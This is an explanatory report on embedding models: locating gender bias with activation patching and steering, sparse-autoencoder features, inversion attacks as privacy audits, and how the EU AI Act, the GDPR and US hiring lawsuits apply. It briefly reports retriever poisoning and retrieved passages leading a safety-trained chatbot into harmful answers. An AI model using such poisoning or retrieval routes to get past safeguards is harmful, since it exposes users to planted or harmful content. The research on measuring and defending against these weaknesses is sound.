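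The researchers' main method is activation patching. They run the model on two versions of a document and save its internal numbers. They then rerun it on one version, replacing the numbers at a single point with those from the other, and measure how much the score changes. Suppose the female version scores 0.60 and the male version 0.62. If the swap raises the female version's score to 0.615, that point accounts for roughly three quarters of the difference.

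The difference was already present in the numbers that represent the gendered words before the model processed them. In most of the models, a few attention heads (components that move information between words) in the last layers then carried it into the final embedding. Switching these heads off reduced the scoring differences, but not for some of the documents where the differences were largest.

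Word matching explained the exceptions. For the query "when is a partner too tall?", the neutral document contained the word "partner" and the gendered versions didn't, so the neutral one matched better. The same attention heads handled both gender and word matching, so removing them to make a search engine fairer could also make it worse at finding relevant documents.

Chen and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers inside the model to push its output in a chosen direction. They calculated the average difference between the model's internal numbers for male and female documents, multiplied it by values between −5 and 5, and added the result while the model processed 100 documents. Adding it at the late attention heads made the model favour female documents at one end of the range and male documents at the other. At the input, the gap between male and female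 documents shrank in both directions, so the added numbers may have acted only as noise.

They call the work a proof of concept that needs more testing before anyone deploys it, and they acknowledge that someone could use the same setting to increase bias. An employer who rents an encoder from OpenAI couldn't use steering, because it requires access to the model's internals.

#### Splitting an embedding into readable features

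The separate numbers in an embedding have no clear meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of many more features, only a few of which are active for any one text. *Xetrieval* (2026) uses one to explain why a document matched a query. The network turns an embedding x into a list of feature strengths c, then tries to rebuild x from them:

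x̂ = Wc + b

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while allowing at most k features to be active. A language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of the feature.

Suppose a job advertisement has feature strengths of 0.8 for "nursing", 0.3 for "night shifts" and 0.1 for "women's names", and a résumé has 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4. If the features are at right angles to one another and b is zero, the dot product is 0.56 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.66. A rejected applicant could then learn that 0.04 of the score came from the "women's names" feature, which is more useful than knowing the total alone.

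Several teams have shown that such features are useful for search. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and Ye, 2024) trained the networks on embeddings of more than 420,000 computer science and astronomy abstracts, and let users strengthen or weaken single features in a query. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) tested how well search still works with embeddings rebuilt from the features. *Latent Terms* (2026) reports that the features are enough like words for BM25, an older word-matching method, to search with them.

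The rebuilt embedding never quite matches the original, which is a serious problem for fairness audits. In the hiring example, a score difference of 0.003 was enough to break the four-fifths rule, so if the rebuilding error changes scores by 0.01, the explanation may leave out the part that disadvantages an applicant. The feature descriptions can also be wrong. For example, a feature labelled "nursing" might respond mainly to women's names. There seems to be no public example of a search or hiring company changing a live system because of these features.

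#### Inversion as an audit

Owners of embeddings can also use attacks to find out what their embeddings contain. If a hospital removes patients' names before embedding its notes, it can run vec2text on the vectors to see whether any names come back. Elaasar and Lopes argue that developers should assess this risk explicitly, and they made a start by comparing commercial encoders. They also prepared a test of a Google encoder but couldn't run it because access to the service was limited, so outside audits depend partly on the access a provider allows.

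A good audit needs a control, such as repeating the attack after shuffling the vectors so that each is paired with the wrong note. If the attack recovers 30% of the diagnoses from the right vectors and 22% from the shuffled ones, most of its correct answers came from guessing common diagnoses. A successful attack with proper controls is strong evidence of a leak, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the vectors are safe, because a better one may succeed later, as happened when random noise was used to protect them.

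LLM2Vec-Gen makes this kind of inspection much easier because its training includes turning the representation back into text. The decoded text was a sensible continuation of the query in more than 81% of cases, but almost never when BehnamGhader and colleagues left out that part of the training. For a question about where polar bears live, the related words included "Arctic" and "snow". The method uses ten vectors that the model produces before averaging them, so it wouldn't work directly on the single embedding stored in a database. Inversion research has shaped advice on storing embeddings, but no provider seems to have announced a change to an encoder because of such an audit.

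### Does responsibility belong with the application?

Many developers would object that safeguards belong in the product, since an encoder is only one component of it. The same encoder may serve a children's library and a police unit that searches for threats, which need opposite rules about harmful text. Only the product's operator knows who is searching, what they may see and what the results are for. Consistent with this view, Google DeepMind's model card leaves monitoring and privacy measures to developers.

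Preventing leaks of stored vectors is largely the operator's responsibility. The operator controls passwords, encryption keys and proper deletion, and no encoder can make up for an unsecured database. Operators can also decide who may add documents, and an employer can delete names from résumés before embedding them.

Faults that come from the encoder's training are harder for an operator to fix. Rewriting queries can't correct an encoder's position bias, for example. Contriever was far easier to poison than most of its rivals, but an operator who looked only at MTEB scores wouldn't know that. Operators can choose a better encoder only if someone has measured and published the difference.

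Safeguards applied after retrieval don't always make up for a bad search result. When BehnamGhader and colleagues gave the safety-trained chatbot Llama 3 ten retrieved passages per harmful request, a classifier flagged 67% of its answers as harmful. The content of the passages seems to matter more than the mere presence of extra text, since the chatbots in *RAG-Safety-Bench* were safest when the retrieved documents were irrelevant.

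Safeguards in the application or the model do not offer much protection against someone who builds their own tool. A person who wants to unmask an anonymous account can download the posts and an encoder and become the operator themselves.

It makes sense for operators to control access and check results, and for encoder makers to publish tests of leakage, bias and poisoning so that operators know an encoder's risks before buying it. The table shows how much each tool helps against the main harms.

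| Tool | Does it carry over? | Leaked vectors | Planted documents | Unequal ranking | Harmful searches and unmasking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Nothing to act on; redirected embeddings are a partial substitute | No help | No help | No help | Fewer harmful results if the operator installs it |
| Query and document filters | Work as they are on text; nothing to act on in vectors alone | No help | Catch some gibberish, miss fluent lies | Little help | Block obvious requests and documents |
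| Red-teaming | Works after change | Finds leaks | Finds weak points | Finds bias through name swaps | Shows what a searcher can find |
| Benchmarks | Work after change | Not in MTEB | Not in MTEB | Not in MTEB | Separate tests exist |
| Logs and rate limits | Work as they are on hosted services; nothing to act on in downloaded models | Slow some inversion attacks | Slow attackers who need many searches | Provide records for audits | Help on the operator's own site |
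| Watermarks | Work after change, to prove copying | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Model cards | Work as they are, but contain few safety results | Could report inversion tests | Could report poisoning tests | Could report bias tests | Can state prohibited uses |
| Interpretability | Works after change, in research so far | Inversion shows what vectors reveal | Might explain a suspicious match | Can locate some causes of bias | Little help |

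## Do existing laws cover systems that generate no text?

Existing laws cover many of these systems, usually because of how a company uses them or whose information they hold. An ordinary embedding model probably falls outside the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, because the European Commission applies those rules to models that generate language, images or video. Hiring software falls under separate EU rules whether or not it generates text, but these don't apply until December 2027. An embedding of a patient's note is personal data for the hospital, and usually also for a company that runs searches on the hospital's behalf. In the United States, job applicants are suing the software companies Eightfold and Workday over applicant scores and rankings. Neither case had reached a final decision by early December 2026.

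### The EU's test for general-purpose models

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has rules for general-purpose models, which developers can build into many products. The provider of such a model must have a policy for complying with copyright law and give information to companies that build on the model. This information could help buyers of encoders, whose makers publish few safety results.

The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) classifies a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that the Commission chose language because models that generate it can typically do a wider range of tasks. The Commission accepts that computation is an "imperfect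 proxy" for how general a model is.

A common estimate of the computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The widely downloaded encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 fails both parts of the test. It generates no text, and with about 22 million parameters, it would need more than 700 trillion training tokens to reach 10²³ operations.

An encoder built from a large language model comes closer to meeting the test. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Another company then turns it into an encoder by contrastive training on a billion more tokens, which adds only 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the total includes the original training, the encoder passes the first part of the test, but it still fails the second because it outputs only vectors.

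The company that made the encoder probably doesn't take on the original developer's duties either. According to Slaughter and May, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the change is significant, which the Commission takes to mean that it used more than a third of the original training computation. In this example, the contrastive training would have to use 5,000 times as much computation to reach that threshold.

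GritLM is a harder case because it can embed or generate text with the same parameters. Its smaller version has about 7 billion parameters and started from Mistral-7B, so it passes the first part of the test if its training covered more than about 2.4 trillion tokens in total. Mistral doesn't seem to have published the number for Mistral-7B. If GritLM passes, it counts as general-purpose even for a company that uses it only for search. The encoder e5-mistral-7b-instruct also started from Mistral-7B but only embeds text, so it fails the test, although its vectors might leak just as much. The Commission designed the test to find models with many abilities, and a model's range of abilities has little to do with how much its vectors leak.

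Rerankers can also fall inside or outside the rules. LinkedIn's reranker scores candidates without generating text, but it is a language model, and the test depends on what a model can do. It has 0.6 billion parameters, so it would meet the test if it was trained on about 28 trillion tokens. Even then, LinkedIn might have no duties under these rules, because they apply mainly to the company that supplies the model, not to one that builds it into its own product.

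#### What the Act's own definition leaves open

The Commission's test is only a guide, and its guidelines aren't legally binding. The Act itself requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Slaughter and May note that a model that can do only a narrow range of tasks isn't general-purpose, even if it passes the Commission's test.

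A lawyer could argue the opposite, that an encoder is general enough to meet the definition even though it fails the test, because companies use the same encoder to search, classify, cluster and detect duplicates. An opponent would reply that in each case the encoder only places texts near or far from each other, and other software does the rest. The Commission would probably prefer the second view, since it chose generation as a sign of generality, but a court could disagree.

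The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the rules covered encoders, that later deadline would apply to OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models, released in January 2024.

### Rules for hiring software

The AI Act also has rules for high-risk systems, which apply according to what a system is used for. High-risk uses include recruitment, in particular filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The rules therefore cover a program that ranks résumés by cosine similarity in the same way as a chatbot that interviews applicants.

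These rules can cover an encoder in one use but not in another. A search engine for court opinions isn't high-risk if it is meant for lawyers, but it may be if meant to help judges research the law. A search that helps someone find a former partner isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

The Act exempts some systems that do preparatory work, but not if they profile people. Scoring how well a person fits a job, based on their work history, is very probably profiling. So a software company very probably couldn't claim the exemption by arguing that its ranking only prepares for a recruiter's decision.

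Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, keep logs and allow human oversight. They must also protect the system against attacks such as data poisoning. Employers who use such a system must tell applicants about it. These duties fit several of the problems with similarity matching fairly well, including the problem that a rejected applicant never learns that a ranking existed.

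The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and most other listed uses.

The two sets of rules also leave a gap. A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system normally has to agree in writing to give the system's provider the information it needs. The Act exempts components that anyone can download under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose models. If an open encoder isn't a general-purpose model, its developer doesn't have to tell a hiring company anything about bias, so the hiring company must test the encoder for bias itself.

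Applicants in the EU have some protection under an older privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they seriously affect someone. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A similarity score that determines who reaches a shortlist could fall under the same rule.

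### Is an embedding personal data?

The GDPR protects information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. It doesn't apply to anonymous data, so a company that could show its embeddings were anonymous would be free to share them or keep them forever.

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the Court of Justice confirmed that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with code numbers instead of names. The Board could match the codes to people using a list that Deloitte didn't have.

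The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, built on this ruling in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which it opened for public comment in July 2026. Under the draft, a person is identifiable if someone could tell them apart from others and treat them differently, using means reasonably likely to be used. Cost, time, available technology and access to other information all affect which means are reasonably likely. Data counts as anonymous only if the chance of identification is insignificant in practice, though it need not be zero.

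The draft has three criteria for testing whether data is anonymous:

- *No record isolation* means that the data contains no unique combination of values relating to a single person.
- *No linkage* means that nobody can connect a record with other data about the same person.
- *No inference* means that nobody can use the data to learn something about a particular person that could affect their rights or interests. General knowledge about the population doesn't count.

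Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails one, the organisation has to check whether someone could actually identify a person as a result.

### Applying the criteria to a patient's note

Suppose a hospital embeds the note "Maria has her first chemotherapy session on Tuesday" and stores the vector with an ID number. Applying the criteria to this case takes some interpretation, and the following analysis is not the EDPB's own.

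The vector almost certainly fails the isolation criterion. Two different notes will hardly ever have the same 768 numbers, and the EDPB writes that a record with more values is more likely to be unique. Adding random noise doesn't help, because it gives even identical notes different vectors. The main exception is a standard sentence such as "Flu vaccine given, no reaction", which would have the same vector for every patient if the hospital added no noise.

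It probably fails the linkage criterion too. Maria's family doctor may have a copy of the note, and anyone with that copy and the same encoder can find the matching vector. The hospital could add noise to prevent an exact match, but the EDPB warns that it is hard to know how much is enough, because noisy data can leak information in unexpected ways.

Whether the vector fails the inference criterion depends on how well someone can decode it. In one test, an attack recovered most of the full names in short hospital notes. If an attack recovers "Maria" and "chemotherapy" from a note, the attacker learns something about a particular person that could affect her job or insurance.

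The EDPB doesn't count it as a violation when an analyst works out salaries from a dataset but gets only one right and can't tell which. An attacker who has the encoder is in a stronger position than this analyst, because they can check which of their reconstructions are right.

The EDPB also suggests checking whether an inference depends on someone's data by repeating it on data produced without that person's record. Shuffling the vectors in an inversion audit serves much the same purpose.

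#### The hospital and its search company

The vector is personal data for the hospital, which can identify the patient from the original notes and the list of ID numbers without inverting the vector.

Whether the vectors are personal data for an outside company depends on its role. A company that runs the search on the hospital's instructions is a processor, and the EDPB judges the data from the hospital's perspective. The vectors are then personal data for the company too, even if it doesn't know how to decode them. The company needs a contract with the hospital that meets the GDPR's requirements, and it must protect the vectors properly.

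An organisation that decides for itself what to do with the vectors is judged by its own ability to identify people from them. The EDPB gives the example of an independent institute that receives excerpts from patient records for research. If that institute received embeddings instead, it would have to consider whether it could find out which encoder the hospital used and whether the notes contained names. It couldn't rely on its lack of expertise if it could easily hire an expert. The EDPB also cautions against arguing that nobody would want to identify the patients, and it doesn't treat a contractual promise not to decode the vectors as equivalent to a legal ban.

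| Who holds the vectors | Whose abilities count | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | The hospital's | Personal data |
| A company that runs the hospital's search | The hospital's | Personal data |
| An independent institute that has the encoder, for notes with names | The institute's | Personal data |
| An independent institute that can't get the encoder, for notes without names | The institute's | Possibly anonymous |

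The last row is uncertain because a note can identify someone without naming them. A phrase like "the mayor's wife" or the mention of a very rare disease could be enough. The institute also has to consider who else might get the vectors. If it is likely to pass them to someone who could identify the patients, they are personal data for the institute as well.

Even if the vectors were anonymous for the institute, the hospital would still have duties. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court held that the Board had to tell commenters who would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data for the Board when it collected them. A hospital that plans to share embeddings of what patients tell it should therefore tell the patients who will receive them, whether or not the recipients can identify anyone from the vectors.

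#### A low success rate isn't a defence

Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. A company therefore could not establish that its database is anonymous just by showing that current attacks recover only a small share of its texts exactly. If an attacker could identify 8% of the patients in a medical database, the company would have to treat the whole database as personal data, unless it handled the vulnerable vectors separately.

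Whether vectors are anonymous can also change over time. The EDPB recommends repeating the assessment because techniques improve and more information becomes available. A hospital that judged its noisy vectors to be anonymous in July 2026 would have had good reason to reassess them in August, when researchers published an attack that removes part of the noise. A security breach that reveals the name of the encoder can also be a reason to reassess.

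### When someone asks for deletion

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, such as when a company no longer needs it or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. There are exceptions. Hospitals, for example, often have a legal duty to keep medical records, but an online shop usually has less reason to keep an old support chat.

The EDPB's draft on anonymisation doesn't cover erasure duties. But if an embedding is personal data, the right to erasure applies to it as well as to the text. A shop that has to delete a customer's chat would then have to delete the embedding too. It would also have to tell any search company that received the embedding to delete it, unless notifying the company is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

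If the shop still has the encoder, it can try to reconstruct the chat from the vector or check whether a known message is in the database. This makes it hard for the shop to claim that the vector became anonymous once the chat was gone.

A normal delete command often leaves the vector in the database's files, so it may not satisfy the law. If the shop erases the customer's record before deleting the vectors, it may also lose the ID number that shows which vectors belong to that customer. It would then have to ask the customer for copies of the messages and embed them again to find the matching vectors.

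### Is a match score a consumer report?

Eightfold sells software that scores job applicants. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, who had applied to companies that use it, sued Eightfold in California state court. The case later moved to federal court, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026).

The main claim is based on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 US law regulating companies that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and employers. An employer must tell an applicant and get permission before obtaining such a report. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer must provide a copy so that the applicant can dispute errors.

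Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026) describes a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in steps of 0.5, that employers can use to rank applicants. The plaintiffs argue that the score and the profile behind it are a consumer report. They say they never received a notice or a copy and had no chance to correct anything. They also bring claims under two California laws.

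The law defines a report as "any written, oral, or other communication of any information" about matters such as a person's character or personal characteristics, if it serves as a factor in decisions like hiring. A number can fit that definition as well as a paragraph can, so it matters little that the software writes no text.

#### How Eightfold calculates the score

The plaintiffs quote a post by an Eightfold engineer that describes three steps:

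1. The software extracts "deep semantic embeddings" from the job description and the applicant's profile. These can show, for example, that a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer may have similar abilities.
2. It calculates more readable features, such as how many skills overlap, whether the applicant's seniority fits the job, and how similar the applicant is to people who have done the job well.
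3. A model trained on tens of millions of past pairs of candidates and jobs combines the features into a score.

The Match Score therefore uses embeddings but isn't just a cosine similarity. The final model learned from known outcomes, and Eightfold's marketing mentions data on who got interviews, offers or jobs, so past bias could enter through that model even if the embeddings were unbiased. The plaintiffs haven't claimed this, because their case is about notice and the right to correct errors, which doesn't require them to prove discrimination.

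#### Eightfold's defence

In April 2026, Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the 1970 law doesn't apply to software that analyses information from applicants for an employer's internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). In its July reply brief, it added that it doesn't compile dossiers from third-party sources or sell reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026). The company accepts that the law applies "regardless of the technology", but denies being the kind of company that the law regulates.

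The plaintiffs and Eightfold disagree about where the data comes from. The plaintiffs cite the company's privacy policy and marketing, which mention sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and allege that it also collects location data and internet activity. Eightfold told HR Brew (2026) that it uses data that applicants choose to submit and data that its customers authorise, and that candidates can view and correct errors. If the court allows the case to continue, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents that should show who is right.

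The plaintiffs also rely on a 2024 circular in which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau indicated that the law can cover algorithmic scores of workers. The Trump administration withdrew the circular in May 2025, FindLaw reports. The court can still reach the same conclusion from the law's wording, but the plaintiffs have lost some official support.

*AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the question as open in October 2026, and no ruling on the motion seems to have appeared since. The law provides for $100 to $1,000 per wilful violation, so one violation for each of 100,000 applicants would come to $10 million to $100 million, plus any punitive damages.

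A win for the plaintiffs would give applicants only limited help. They could correct a wrong job title in their profile, but they couldn't do much with a copy of an embedding. A win would probably not affect an employer that runs a free encoder on its own computers, using only the résumés it receives, because no outside company supplies a report.

### Is the software company liable for discrimination?

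Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software, in February 2023. He and other applicants claim its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, and they later added claims about sex. Part of the case relies on disparate impact, the doctrine that a hiring practice can be illegal if it excludes one group more than others without good reason, even unintentionally. The doctrine applies whether the practice is a written test, a human habit or a list of vectors.

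Workday isn't the employer, which complicates the claims against it. The court rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of its customers, because they may have delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026)). In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that courts grant such permission almost routinely.

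On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin also let claims under California law continue. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain that Workday can be liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable, and even if the applicant lives in another state. The judge also allowed one plaintiff to argue that the tools use proxies for disability, such as employment gaps for medical leave. She dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's new race claim and removed the argument that Workday is liable as an employer for screening its own job applicants with the tools, because the plaintiffs had added both without her permission.

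These decisions mean that the claims can proceed. The court hasn't found that Workday's software discriminates.

#### Three features and thousands of employers

The plaintiffs now want to represent applicants across the country. Workday opposed this on 10 November 2026 and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age group.

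The dispute concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Embeddings are typically used for such tasks, but the published descriptions of the filings don't include the technique behind these features, which could instead compare lists of skills. Workday argues that two companies built the features using different training data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to set them up.

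Workday's argument about differences is serious. A group lawsuit needs a common question that the court can answer for everyone, and an applicant whom Spotlight scored may have little in common with one whom Fetch didn't find. But the plaintiffs could reply that all customers who used the same feature ran the same model. If that model placed older applicants' résumés slightly further from every job description, the same fault would affect thousands of employers.

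Proving this would take records of who applied, what score they got and whom the employer chose. Applicants don't have these records, and some employers may not have kept them. A test that changes the names or graduation dates on applications could show that the software reacts to them, but not how many real applicants lost a place on a shortlist as a result.

The federal government has become less willing to help with such claims. In a June 2026 memo, the Justice Department argued that the federal guidelines on disparate impact conflict with Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination. Mills reports that the attorneys general of 14 states replied in September that the doctrine is still valid. The memo doesn't prevent applicants from suing on their own.

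New York City's Local Law 144 applies to tools that substantially assist hiring decisions by producing a score, classification or recommendation, so it can cover a ranking made from embeddings. Employers who use such tools must have an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and give candidates ten business days' notice. The law has been in force since July 2023, but in December 2025 the state comptroller found the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to Mills, the city has investigated employers on its own initiative since January 2026 and has issued its first real fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day.
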